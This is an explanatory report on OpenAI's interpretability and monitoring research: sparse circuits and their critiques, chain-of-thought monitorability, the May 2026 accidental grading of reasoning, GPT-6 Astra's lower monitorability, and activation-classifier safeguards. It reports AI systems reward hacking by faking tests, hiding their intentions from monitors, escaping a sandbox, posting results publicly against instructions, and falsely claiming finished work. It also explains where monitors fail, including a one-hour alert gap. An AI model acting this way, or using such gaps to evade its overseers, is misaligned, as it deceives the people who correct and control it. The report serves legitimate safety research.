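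For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. They put a switch on every node, meaning a neuron, a channel in an attention layer, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the model's shared memory. A training procedure then turned off as many switches as possible while keeping the error on the task low. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, equivalent to always giving the correct token a probability of about 86%.

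Gao and colleagues turned a node off by freezing it at its average activation over the training data, rather than setting it to zero, so that it no longer carried any information about the current input. The size of a circuit is the number of nonzero weights that connect its remaining nodes.

OpenAI's researchers tested the circuits in two ways. When they froze everything outside a circuit, it still did the task, so it was sufficient. When they froze only the circuit, the model did the task much worse, so the circuit was also necessary. Both tests are useful because a circuit could be sufficient even if the model normally did the task some other way, and a part that only reads the opening quotation mark might be necessary but unable to complete the string by itself.

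### How a model closes a quotation mark

A Python string must close with the same quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. To close the string in `print("hello`, a model therefore has to track which mark opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections and works in two steps.

In the first step, two neurons in the first layer process the opening quotation mark and produce two signals. One signal is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects quotation marks. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it indicates the type.

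The second step happens ten layers later, in an attention layer, where the model can bring information from earlier tokens into the current one. The model scores each earlier token by multiplying a number from the current token, the query, by a number from the earlier one, the key. It turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, then sums a third number from each token, the value, weighted by that token's share. In this circuit the query is roughly constant, the key is the signal that detects quotation marks, and the value is the signal that records their type.

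With invented numbers, suppose the query is 1, the key is 6 at the opening mark and 0 at ten other tokens, and the value is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single one and 0 elsewhere. Each token's share is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score, so the opening mark gets *e*⁶ ÷ (*e*⁶ + 10), or about 98%. The last token receives about 0.98 if the opening mark was double and −0.98 if it was single. The model then only has to turn a positive number into a double mark and a negative number into a single one.

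Gao and colleagues are confident that this is how the model closes strings in their task, but they know less about what the same parts do elsewhere. The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. Only some of the nodes have the same meaning throughout the training data.

### Predicting a mistake

The evidence for a second circuit is more impressive, because Gao and colleagues used it to predict errors. The task is to close a flat list with `]` and a nested list (a list inside another list) with `]]`. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and predicts `]]` if the average is high enough.

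Averaging is an unreliable way to count opening brackets because the result also depends on the number of tokens. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 for a flat list with one bracket in 10 tokens. The model should therefore fail to close a very long nested list correctly. It should also wrongly put two closing brackets on a flat list if an earlier comment contains a stray opening bracket.

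Both predictions held in the full model, with no nodes removed. The trick with long lists also worked on dense models of similar capability. By Sharkey and colleagues' standard of prediction, this is a small example of understanding a network.

Gao and colleagues simplified the circuit partly by hand, removing parts they judged redundant and rescaling two activations to compensate. The simplified circuit also leaves out 59 attention channels and neurons, which have 1,217 connections between them. They only partly explained a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. They chose all three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

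### What sparsity costs

Across the 20 tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that was equally good at predicting code. Making a model sparser without making it larger also makes it less capable, but adding neurons while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes it more capable and makes its circuits smaller. OpenAI took this to suggest that it could build larger models "that are both capable and interpretable".

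Gao and colleagues were less optimistic in the paper, writing that it was still a challenge to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. Training on more text made the models better at predicting code but generally made their circuits larger.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same capability. The announcement mentions this inefficiency but does not give the figure.

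Better software would make sparse models more efficient, but some of the inefficiency comes from the hardware. AI chips are fast because they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second this way, but only about 60 trillion on its more flexible circuits. The nonzero weights in a sparse model are scattered irregularly, so the chip must either multiply many zeros on its fast circuits or use the slower ones. Gao and colleagues argue that even a chip designed for sparse models could not fully remove this disadvantage, because it would need extra space for wiring. They conclude that such models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities".

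### From small circuits to frontier models

If nobody will ever train a frontier model this way, the method can improve the safety of frontier models only indirectly. OpenAI's argument seems to have four steps:

1. The circuits show how the sparse models actually work.
2. Larger sparse models will have readable circuits for more complex behaviour.
3. Those circuits will help to explain dense models, which companies actually use.
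4. Such explanations will help people to judge whether a frontier model is safe.

The first step has had the most outside scrutiny, partly because OpenAI released its sparse models, circuits and code. Jacob Drori, a fellow in Anthropic's research programme, trained his own sparse models on simple stories and tested them on three language tasks. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), he mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits, although the advantage was weaker on one task. He also found that the circuits looked interpretable, but saw several signs that they did not match what the full models were doing.

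One test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which the model should continue with "him". A circuit could get this right by using the gender of the first name, or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender, which works only if the two names differ in gender. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences where the names differed in gender. He then tried sentences with two names of the same gender, where the second method always fails. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% on these sentences, so it could not have been relying on the second method. But in 100 searches from different starting points, Drori often found a circuit that used only that method.

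He also invented a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a man's name with "is" and a woman's with "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy, although the model had no reason to have learned it. The circuit for choosing real pronouns needed about 10. In other cases, a node responded to women's names in the circuit but to men's names in the full model.

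These failures are possible because the search chooses which parts to switch off. A commenter on Drori's post pointed out that in a large network, the search can switch off important nodes whose effects happen to cancel out. The remaining circuit may then give the right answers for reasons that have little to do with the original model. The commenter suggested switching off random or deliberately awkward sets of nodes instead, so that a circuit would have to work whichever other nodes were active.

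The criticism applies to some of OpenAI's results more than others. Drori blames the search for circuits, not sparse training. He set the removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, and later wrote that OpenAI's method of freezing them at their averages might have been more faithful. OpenAI also checked that its circuits were necessary, and its bracket circuit correctly predicted odd mistakes in the full model, which a circuit that misrepresented the model would be unlikely to do. But OpenAI did not report a test like this for most of the 20 tasks, so the 16-fold reduction is less well supported than the explanation of the brackets.

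Gao and colleagues had already written that their circuits did not pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing. In that test, the behaviour should not change when researchers replace the activation of a supposedly irrelevant node with its activation on other, randomly chosen text, or when they swap any two activations that they claim mean the same thing. Gao and colleagues found the first requirement much harder to meet than their own test, and they met the second only for some tasks. They thought their simpler test was unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it was, but Drori's results make that harder to accept without further checks.

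### Most of the model remains unexplained

A circuit for closing strings shows that one part of a model is interpretable, but OpenAI acknowledged that large parts of its sparse models' computation "remain uninterpreted". In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), without first choosing a task, estimated how much of a sparse model is interpretable.

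The researchers set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a rule for when the weight matters, such as "after an opening quotation mark". To test the rule, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule applied, which had to undo at least 75% of the increase in the model's loss. Restoring the weight everywhere else could undo no more than 25%. For example, if removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010 and restoring it where the rule applies leaves the loss only 0.002 too high, that undoes 80% of the increase. The rule also had to hold up on text that the language model had not seen.

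About 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from OpenAI's sparse model passed, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a small dense model. Those two models were trained on different kinds of text, so a fairer comparison is between the two models Drori trained with the same design and data. In that pair, 9.6% of weights passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. These results support sparse training without relying on the disputed search for circuits.

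Around 85% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model had no short rule that reliably passed the test. Among weights with a large effect, about a quarter had one. A rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes, and the test covered just one type of layer.

Nobody knows whether the share would rise or fall in a larger model. Gao and colleagues warn that circuits for complex behaviour in capable models would be extremely large even if all went well, and that people might need AI to understand them. They accept that capable models may do some things in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, asked in a comment on Gao's forum post about the paper how the method would scale to circuits for a model's high-level goals and principles, which would presumably need far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

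### Linking sparse models to dense ones

One of OpenAI's two ideas for the third step is that sparse and dense models may share patterns of computation. If so, researchers could learn the patterns from a sparse model and then look for them in a dense one. Gao wrote in his forum post that the main aim was to build a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, and that this could help to develop a general theory of cognition.

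The evidence that sparse and dense models share patterns is weak. Both tend to predict the same tokens poorly, but they could do so for different reasons. Long lists caused errors in both kinds of model, which is stronger evidence, but this is only one behaviour.

The second idea is to connect a sparse model to a particular dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a series of "bridges", which translate each model's activations into the other's at every layer. They trained both so that a computation could start in one model, pass through a bridge and finish in the other, and still give predictions close to the dense model's.

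The researchers then gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they changed the signal that records the type of quotation mark to its value for a single one. They used the bridge to translate this change and applied it to the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect. OpenAI calls these results preliminary. The dense model had only four layers, and the researchers chose the signals by hand.

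The experiments show that a signal in the sparse model corresponds to something that affects the dense one, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit. According to the paper, a bridge is also a kind of sparse autoencoder, with the sparse model's activations as its features. So it could have the same weakness as the autoencoder for GPT-4, whose reconstructions lost much of the model's ability.

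In August 2026, researchers outside OpenAI published a way to get sparse parts from a dense model without training a new one. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a weight matrix as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. This creates intermediate units that each read from a few inputs and write to a few outputs. Researchers can switch these units on and off to look for circuits. The method matched the accuracy of rival methods with less than 1% of the data they used.

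Yan and colleagues applied it to models with up to 27 billion weights, far larger than OpenAI's sparse models. This makes OpenAI's hope of extracting sparse circuits from existing models more plausible. But in the largest model they replaced only one matrix. They replaced all the main matrices at once only in the smallest version of GPT-2, and had to retrain the nonzero values to do it. They also measured success mainly by circuit size and by tests of sufficiency and necessity, so Drori's concerns may apply here too, and the smaller circuits may still be hard to understand even though they are easier to study.

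### Whether the explanations would make models safer

For the last step, Gao and colleagues suggest explaining only part of a frontier model's behavior. Researchers could train a sparse model to match the frontier model only on a narrow, important set of inputs, such as those involving deception, refusals or the pursuit of goals. They wrote that this could be "a valuable tool for safety cases". It would save computing power, but researchers would have to know which inputs to include. If a model deceived people only in situations nobody had thought of, a sparse model trained on familiar examples might not contain the relevant circuit.

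Google DeepMind has reached a different conclusion about how ambitious interpretability research should be. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) wrote that its team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering over the previous year. The team now chooses problems directly relevant to making advanced AI go well and measures its progress on practical tasks.

In the same month, Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defended the attempt to understand networks fully, though he noted that he was not speaking for his whole team. He argued that understanding matters most for questions that outward behaviour can't settle, such as whether a model is scheming. This was also the 2023 plan's main reason for looking inside models. He added that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

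One commenter replied that full understanding is probably impossible, because being certain of any answer about a model would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in it that could make the answer wrong. The commenter also asked why the work should be called ambitious if researchers settle for explanations that are only more reliable than other methods. The objection is serious for a safety case that claims a model has no mechanism for deception. It matters less when investigating a particular failure, where a partial explanation can still be useful.

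Gao accepts that the field is far from its goal. He wrote that every existing technique gets "a score of precisely zero" on the strongest tests researchers can devise, so they have to use weaker tests. He suggested an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 model, as a target.

### Why this is a research bet

OpenAI calls the project "a very ambitious bet", which is accurate. The possible benefit is large, but each step towards it is uncertain. None of the company's safety arguments, including those about current products, depends on sparse models, and it has not described using them on a model it deploys.

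Sparse-model research would become a supporting tool if OpenAI linked a sparse model to one it was training or had released, and used the sparse model's circuits to flag suspicious behaviour or decide what to test. Yan and colleagues' method might allow this sooner than bridges would, since it starts from an existing model. Building a larger sparse model would not be enough. Even a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-3 would be a scientific result about a model nobody uses, unless OpenAI applied what it learned to its other models.

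Sparse circuits would have to provide evidence that a safety case needs in order to become a core pillar. OpenAI might argue, for example, that it could trust a model with dangerous access because researchers had traced how the model decides whether to deceive its users. To make that argument, OpenAI would need a reliable way to show that the circuits match what the full model does. Gao and colleagues wrote that any safety guarantee based on interpretability requires such a check, and that their own check does not meet the standard they want.

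## Reading the chain of thought as a form of interpretability

It may take researchers many years to explain anything about a frontier model with sparse circuits, but companies can already read a model's chain of thought. When OpenAI announced its sparse models, it called this practice chain-of-thought interpretability and treated it as more useful for now than reverse engineering. Whether that name is accurate depends on how often the reasons a model writes down are its real reasons.

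### Working on paper

A model's chain of thought can contain both steps the model used to reach its answer and explanations that only accompany the answer. Similarly, a pupil doing long division on paper needs the digits she writes down, because she can't hold them all in her head. But if a teacher asks how she knew that 7 × 8 is 56, she may write that she added sevens, even though she remembered the answer.

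*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why some of the chain of thought has to be part of the calculation. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, in which information moves only from earlier layers to later ones while the model computes a token. A result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes a token and then reads it. For example, if a hypothetical network had 50 layers and a problem took 200 sequential steps, each using one layer, the model would need at least four passes and would have to write down at least three intermediate results.

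Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud. On easier problems, a model has only a propensity to do so, which further training could remove. Faking the test result was probably one of these easier problems for the coding agent, since changing one expected value takes little thought. Even on hard problems, a model might write out only the harmless part of its reasoning. It could also use ordinary words with private meanings, although current models learned to write from human text and mostly use words as people do.

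Fully checking whether a chain of thought is faithful to the process that produced the answer requires already understanding that process. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI researchers Guan, Wang and colleagues instead measure monitorability, which they define as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm.

A chain of thought can be faithful without being monitorable. Guan and colleagues give the example of accurate reasoning in French read by a monitor that doesn't understand French. Unfaithful reasoning can still be monitorable. If the coding agent planned to change the expected value to save effort but wrote that the test was outdated, its stated reason would be false, but a monitor could still see that it planned the change. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) divides the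 problem into legibility, which is whether a reader can follow the text, and coverage, which is whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer.

Reading the chain of thought is therefore a form of interpretability when the text is part of the computation, because the text then gives at least some of the reason for the output. When the text only accompanies the computation, it is a useful account that may be true but needs corroboration. A monitor often can't tell which kind of text it is reading, so OpenAI's name for the practice describes its aim better than what it can guarantee.

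### Catching reward hacks, and punishing the evidence

Baker and colleagues published OpenAI's first large test of the idea, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, in March 2025. They used GPT-4o to monitor a more capable reasoning model for reward hacking as it trained on coding tasks. Many hacks were easy to detect because, as Futurism reported, the model often wrote "Let's hack" first. The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* describes a run in which the model replaced 19 project files with non-functional copies until every test passed. Two kinds of hack spread to nearly all the training environments, and the researchers had to fix the flaws by hand.

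GPT-4o caught about 95% of the hacks when it had access to the model's chain of thought, and about 60% when it had only the model's actions. This was encouraging because GPT-4o was weaker than the model it monitored, and the 2023 plan depended on people and weaker systems being able to check stronger ones.

Baker and colleagues then tried using the monitor to stop the hacking. In a separate experiment, a model received a reward of 1 if its code passed the tests and the monitor found nothing wrong with its reasoning, and 0 otherwise. The model hacked less often than one trained without the monitor, but did not stop. It learned to leave its intentions out of the chain of thought, and the monitor no longer detected the hacks that remained.

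This experiment made concealment easier than it would usually be. The model was not a frontier one, it could cheat by editing the test files, and the monitor had access only to its reasoning. A monitor with access to the edits would have caught almost all of them. The scoring also gave the model little incentive to stop cheating. An honest failure and a detected hack both earned 0, so a model that was likely to fail lost nothing by cheating. A hack with a 10% chance of going unnoticed had an expected reward of 0.1. A reward of −1 for detected hacks would have lowered that to 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and the model might have learned to stop cheating before it learned to hide it.

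The study is good evidence that penalising a chain of thought can make it less informative, but poor evidence of how often this happens in commercial training. It also gives some experimental support to Jan Leike's rule against training on evidence intended for validation, although for written reasoning and not for activations.

### The case for leaving it alone

In a July 2025 paper, Korbak and colleagues asked the whole industry to follow this rule. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, all writing as individuals. Jakub Pachocki was one of them. Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman, who had both left OpenAI, endorsed the paper.

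The argument starts from a similarity between the chain of thought and activations. Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding the final answer, and they don't directly grade either one. Both can therefore contain things a model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to cheat. Earlier chatbots also wrote out their reasoning when asked to think step by step, but that text was part of the answer, so training had shaped it to look helpful and harmless.

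Korbak and colleagues list several ways in which companies could lose this advantage:

- As companies scale up training that rewards only correct answers, models may drift away from readable English, because nothing in the reward favours it.
- A company might grade the reasoning directly, for example to make it shorter or less offensive.
- Training on final answers might affect the reasoning indirectly, because the same weights produce both.
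- New designs might let models do long calculations in their activations without writing anything.

Most of these changes have ordinary commercial reasons, since shorter reasoning is cheaper and customers may dislike offensive text. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. For example, a company might go back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability fell during training.

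They did not ask for an absolute ban on grading the reasoning. They thought a company might reasonably grade it if doing so greatly improved a model's alignment and made the model only slightly harder to monitor. They also declined to recommend showing the chain of thought to users. Showing it would let users report worrying passages, but it would also put companies under pressure to make the reasoning look respectable.

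The argument is strongest for harms that take a lot of planning, such as a model secretly copying its own weights to an outside server. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether all the most serious harms need such planning. An agent with enough access could delete a hospital's records and their backups with two commands. The need to think out loud does not protect against harms of this kind, and more of them become possible as companies give agents more access.

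### Putting a number on monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) followed in December with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. All of them require a way to determine what a model did or why without relying on what it wrote.

In an intervention evaluation, researchers change one thing in the prompt and check whether the model's behaviour changes. For example, they might add a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model then chooses D more often, the note must have caused the change, and the monitor should find signs of its influence in the chain of thought. These tests come closest to interpretability as defined here, because the monitor has to detect why the behaviour changed.

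Process evaluations use mathematics and physics problems that have only a few known ways to solve them. In one, the model calculates the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, from its average lifetime and the distance it travels. Experts listed three valid routes to the answer, so a model that gets it right almost certainly used one of them. The monitor has to find that route in the chain of thought.

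Other evaluations use outcomes that researchers can check directly. For example, if a model's code passes all the tests for an impossible coding task, the model must have cheated. The monitor then has to detect the cheating.

Guan and colleagues score a monitor by multiplying the share of bad runs it flags by the share of harmless runs it clears. A monitor with shares of 90% and 80% scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0. The score doesn't depend on how often a model misbehaves, so researchers can use it to compare a model that cheats often with one that rarely does. For the same reason, it doesn't show what share of a monitor's alarms will be false. A monitor with both shares at 99% scores 0.98, but if only one run in 100 involves misbehaviour, half of its alarms will be false.

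The intervention tests need an adjustment because a model given the hint might have chosen D anyway. Suppose it picks D 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint then accounts for at least 60 of those 85 points, or 71% of the D answers. Guan and colleagues give a monitor full marks for this part of the score if it attributes at least 71% of the D answers to the hint. This standard is lenient. If the model followed the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guessed among four options, the hint caused 94% of the D answers, and a monitor could miss a quarter of the answers the hint caused and still get full marks.

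By these measures, most reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor. Monitors that read only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers, and longer reasoning generally helped. Monitors did worse in some evaluations. In one, models judged who was in the wrong in personal stories from Reddit, and monitors could seldom tell when a model had sided with the user because the user wrote the story. In another, the model's tools were broken, and monitors missed cases where it claimed to have finished the task anyway. Such a lie takes no planning, so these cases fit Korbak and colleagues' distinction between necessity and propensity.

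OpenAI also looked for the decline that Korbak and colleagues feared. In reinforcement learning runs for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, monitorability rose early and then stayed roughly level, apart from a considerable dip midway through the Codex run. OpenAI acknowledged that two runs are too few to rule out a problem at larger scales.

Larger models raised a different concern because they can do more computation in their activations for each token they write. OpenAI trained a series of models spanning a hundredfold range of initial training compute. It found that a smaller model reasoning for longer could match a larger one reasoning briefly, and was easier to monitor. The smaller model costs more to run and may be slightly less capable, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. It suggested that companies might have to accept these drawbacks in high-stakes uses, but did not promise to do so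 itself.

In another experiment, Guan and colleagues tested the evaluations themselves. They rewarded one model for making its reasoning uninformative, and its score fell sharply as its chain of thought shrank, sometimes to filler such as the single word "Weasel". They penalised another model only for mentioning three topics, including reward hacking. Its score dropped slightly in one of the 13 evaluations, with no general decline. The evaluations can therefore detect a broad loss of monitorability, but they could easily miss a narrow loss that none of them covers.

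OpenAI later released part of the test suite and added results for several earlier models, including o3 and GPT-5, to those models' system cards, according to its alignment blog. This is close to what Korbak and colleagues had asked for.

### The accident of May 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally broken its own rule by letting AI graders that helped set the reward see the chain of thought during some training of recent models. It found the problem after building a system to detect such grading and running it on past training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the trajectories (complete records of the model's attempts at a task).

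OpenAI concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have done much damage. The graders gave similar rewards whether or not they could see the reasoning, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected training. OpenAI also reran training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the score did not change, but did not repeat this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI sent an early draft to Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned. Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI. The reviewer estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the extra worry about deploying the affected models. But both of OpenAI's tests would miss a rare and specific effect. For example, if a model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories and the grader penalized only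 those trajectories, the model might learn to stop mentioning it while the graders' average rewards and the monitorability score barely changed.

That would involve only about 15 trajectories in a million (1.5% of 0.1%, although the review gives a figure ten times higher). But frontier training is so large that even a tiny fraction of it may exceed the training in most published experiments on this question. All but one of OpenAI's own experiments put more samples under this kind of pressure than the accident did in any released model. The reviewer found these experiments convincing for the properties they tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. But nobody had tested whether a model would stop mentioning misaligned goals, and the reviewer estimated a chance of perhaps 3% that the accident had suppressed such mentions or similar evidence.

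Such a model might still reveal its plans when it tried to do something harmful, because it would need to think the plan through. The loss would be greater for research, since OpenAI might have missed a sign of misalignment. Later models trained on this model's outputs might also leave the same things unsaid. These problems affect validation more than catching a harmful action in progress.

OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions, but it kept the scale of its training confidential and left some claims without public evidence. The reviewer wrote that the post would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic made the same mistake in around 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that this was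 at least its second such incident.

### Astra's reasoning becomes less informative

Four months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra stated that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The system card calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*, and reports lower scores than Sol's at most output lengths, which suggests that Astra's lower score isn't just a result of writing less. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade monitoring when researchers pushed it to, but found no evidence of hidden messages in its reasoning.

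One reason for trusting the chain of thought also weakened in 2026. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented models' poor control over their reasoning as reassuring, since a model that can't shape its reasoning can't easily hide anything in it. Researchers gave models instructions such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in the reasoning. Most models succeeded less than 10% of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. By September, Forkast reported, the success rate had risen from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra.

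The decline complicates OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned, because the monitor that raised 73 serious flags for Sol and 34 for Astra in simulated coding tasks read the models' reasoning. To illustrate with made-up rates, if the monitor raised no false alarms but caught 90% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 60% of Astra's, the true numbers would be about 81 for Sol and 57 for Astra, an improvement of 30% instead of 53%. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra behaves better, including tests that check its actions, but the drop in flags is harder to interpret because the monitor may also be missing more misbehaviour.

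OpenAI's overview does not give a cause for the decrease. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes some outside experts' worries about Astra's use of looped transformers, which run the same layers several times before writing a token. In the earlier example, a 50-layer network that looped four times could complete all 200 steps without writing down any intermediate results. The experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning, though they did not claim that looping had necessarily made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

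A better monitor might not solve the problem. In the training experiments in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, replacing a weak monitor with a much stronger one raised the two monitorability scores by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average. The stronger monitor helped only when the chain of thought contained something that predicted the behaviour.

### Whether it replaced the search for problematic internals

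Chain-of-thought monitoring now does part of the validation that the 2023 plan assigned to interpretability, in some ways better than the tools of 2023 could. A monitor can read everything a model writes, whereas GPT-4 explained only a few of GPT-2's neurons well. OpenAI also uses this monitoring on its most capable models. It monitors Astra's full trajectories, including the reasoning, during internal use, and has extended misalignment monitoring to all external use of Astra that involves tools.

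Reading a model's reasoning can also help validate other evidence. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reports that special training reduced o3's rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. The rate might have fallen because the model recognised the tests, and OpenAI wrote that its results relied on being able to "read and trust the models' reasoning". OpenAI also reported on its alignment blog that o3 and newer models reasoned increasingly about grading and oversight during part of their training, which tests of behaviour alone could easily have missed.

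Monitoring can show that a model planned to sabotage a particular task. However, even many clean transcripts don't show what the model would do in a situation it hasn't encountered, which is what Leike hoped to learn from its internals. Korbak and colleagues warn that where a model doesn't need to write out its reasoning, monitoring "does not by itself produce strong evidence of safety", because the harmful reasoning could take place in its activations.

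To draw a stronger conclusion from a clean chain of thought, developers would have to show that the model can't do serious harm without writing its reasoning down. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes testing which dangerous capabilities a model has without its chain of thought. If a model could sabotage a codebase only when it reasoned at length, a clean transcript would be much stronger evidence that it hadn't done so. But looped designs would make that limit harder to show, and a model might deliberately fail the test. Outsiders can do little to settle this. METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, wrote after evaluating Sol that ordinary pre-release tests can't validate whether monitoring remains reliable as training continues, because that validation requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

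In December 2025, OpenAI described chain-of-thought monitoring as "complementary to mechanistic interpretability, not as a replacement for it". Korbak and colleagues suggest combining the two by checking whether methods that examine a model's internals also identify the words that a monitor flags as important. Agreement would be some evidence that the chain of thought is part of the model's computation.

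Chain-of-thought monitoring is a supporting tool in OpenAI's current safety argument. In its overview of Astra, the company called alignment its primary way to prevent misaligned behaviour and monitoring an additional layer of protection. It hopes to rely on the method more heavily, and wrote in 2025 that it could become "a load-bearing layer". The method would become central to the safety argument if OpenAI made a safety claim that depended on readable reasoning. Astra's results make that plan risky. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, predicts that within a year the method will very probably no longer work for what OpenAI now uses it for.

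The chain of thought is informative because OpenAI rewards models for their answers and tries to leave the reasoning alone. The same approach makes the method fragile, because it gives OpenAI no direct control over whether the reasoning stays readable. If OpenAI started to reward readable or honest-looking reasoning, it could no longer be sure that the text meant what it seemed to mean.

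## Activation classifiers and safety cases in 2026

A model produces activations whenever it computes, and OpenAI can record them even when the model leaves its reasons out of its chain of thought. In August 2026, about two weeks before it reported that Astra had become harder to monitor, OpenAI announced a monitoring system that starts with activations. In September it began to set out what a developer should have to show before continuing a training run.

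### The August safeguards

The announcement followed an attack in July, in which OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped their sandbox and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. It also followed early tests of Astra that left OpenAI unable to rule out Critical cyber capability. Astra was not involved in the attack.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. It named three safeguards that it was strengthening. Monitoring detects worrying behaviour so that the company can respond, alignment makes such behaviour less likely, and security measures limit what a model can reach. Of the three, only monitoring makes use of the model's internals in OpenAI's description. It works in stages:

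1. Activation classifiers run on every token the model generates and pass on anything suspicious.
2. Automated investigators examine the model's tool use, whatever reasoning is available and the full sequence of events. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. Harder cases go to investigators that use more computing power.
3. The system alerts staff. OpenAI aims to do this within 30 minutes of the monitoring system surfacing the activity.
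4. If the activity looks like a violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The last rule is strict, because staff have to pause a run even if they are only unsure about it. But the two half-hours add up to an hour, counted from when the system detects something. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that took about an hour to find a hole in its sandbox. The model then posted its results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, despite instructions to post them only to an internal chat. An alert that arrives after an hour is useful only if the sandbox holds for that long or the damage takes longer to happen.

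Before August, OpenAI mainly monitored internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning, and did not monitor every run that used tools. It now requires the new system for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, OpenAI requires it for all use with tools.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring requires additional compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though this varies widely between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not disclose what share of its total compute it monitors, so outsiders can't calculate the overall expense. OpenAI told The Register that it would not pass the cost of monitoring on to customers.

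### How a classifier turns activations into an alert

OpenAI's August post doesn't give the design of its classifiers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*), where σ(*s*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*⁻ˢ)

Here *a* is the list of activations at one layer for one token, *w* is the list of weights the classifier has learned, one for each activation, and *b* is an offset. The function σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1, which is the estimated probability that the token is part of the behaviour being classified.

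Suppose a classifier reads three activations, with weights *w* = (2, −1, 1) and bias *b* = −3. For a token with activations (2.5, 1, 1), the total is 5 − 1 + 1 − 3 = 2 and *p* is about 0.88. For a second token with activations (0.5, 1, 1), the total is −2 and *p* is about 0.12. A classifier with a threshold of 0.8 would flag only the first token.

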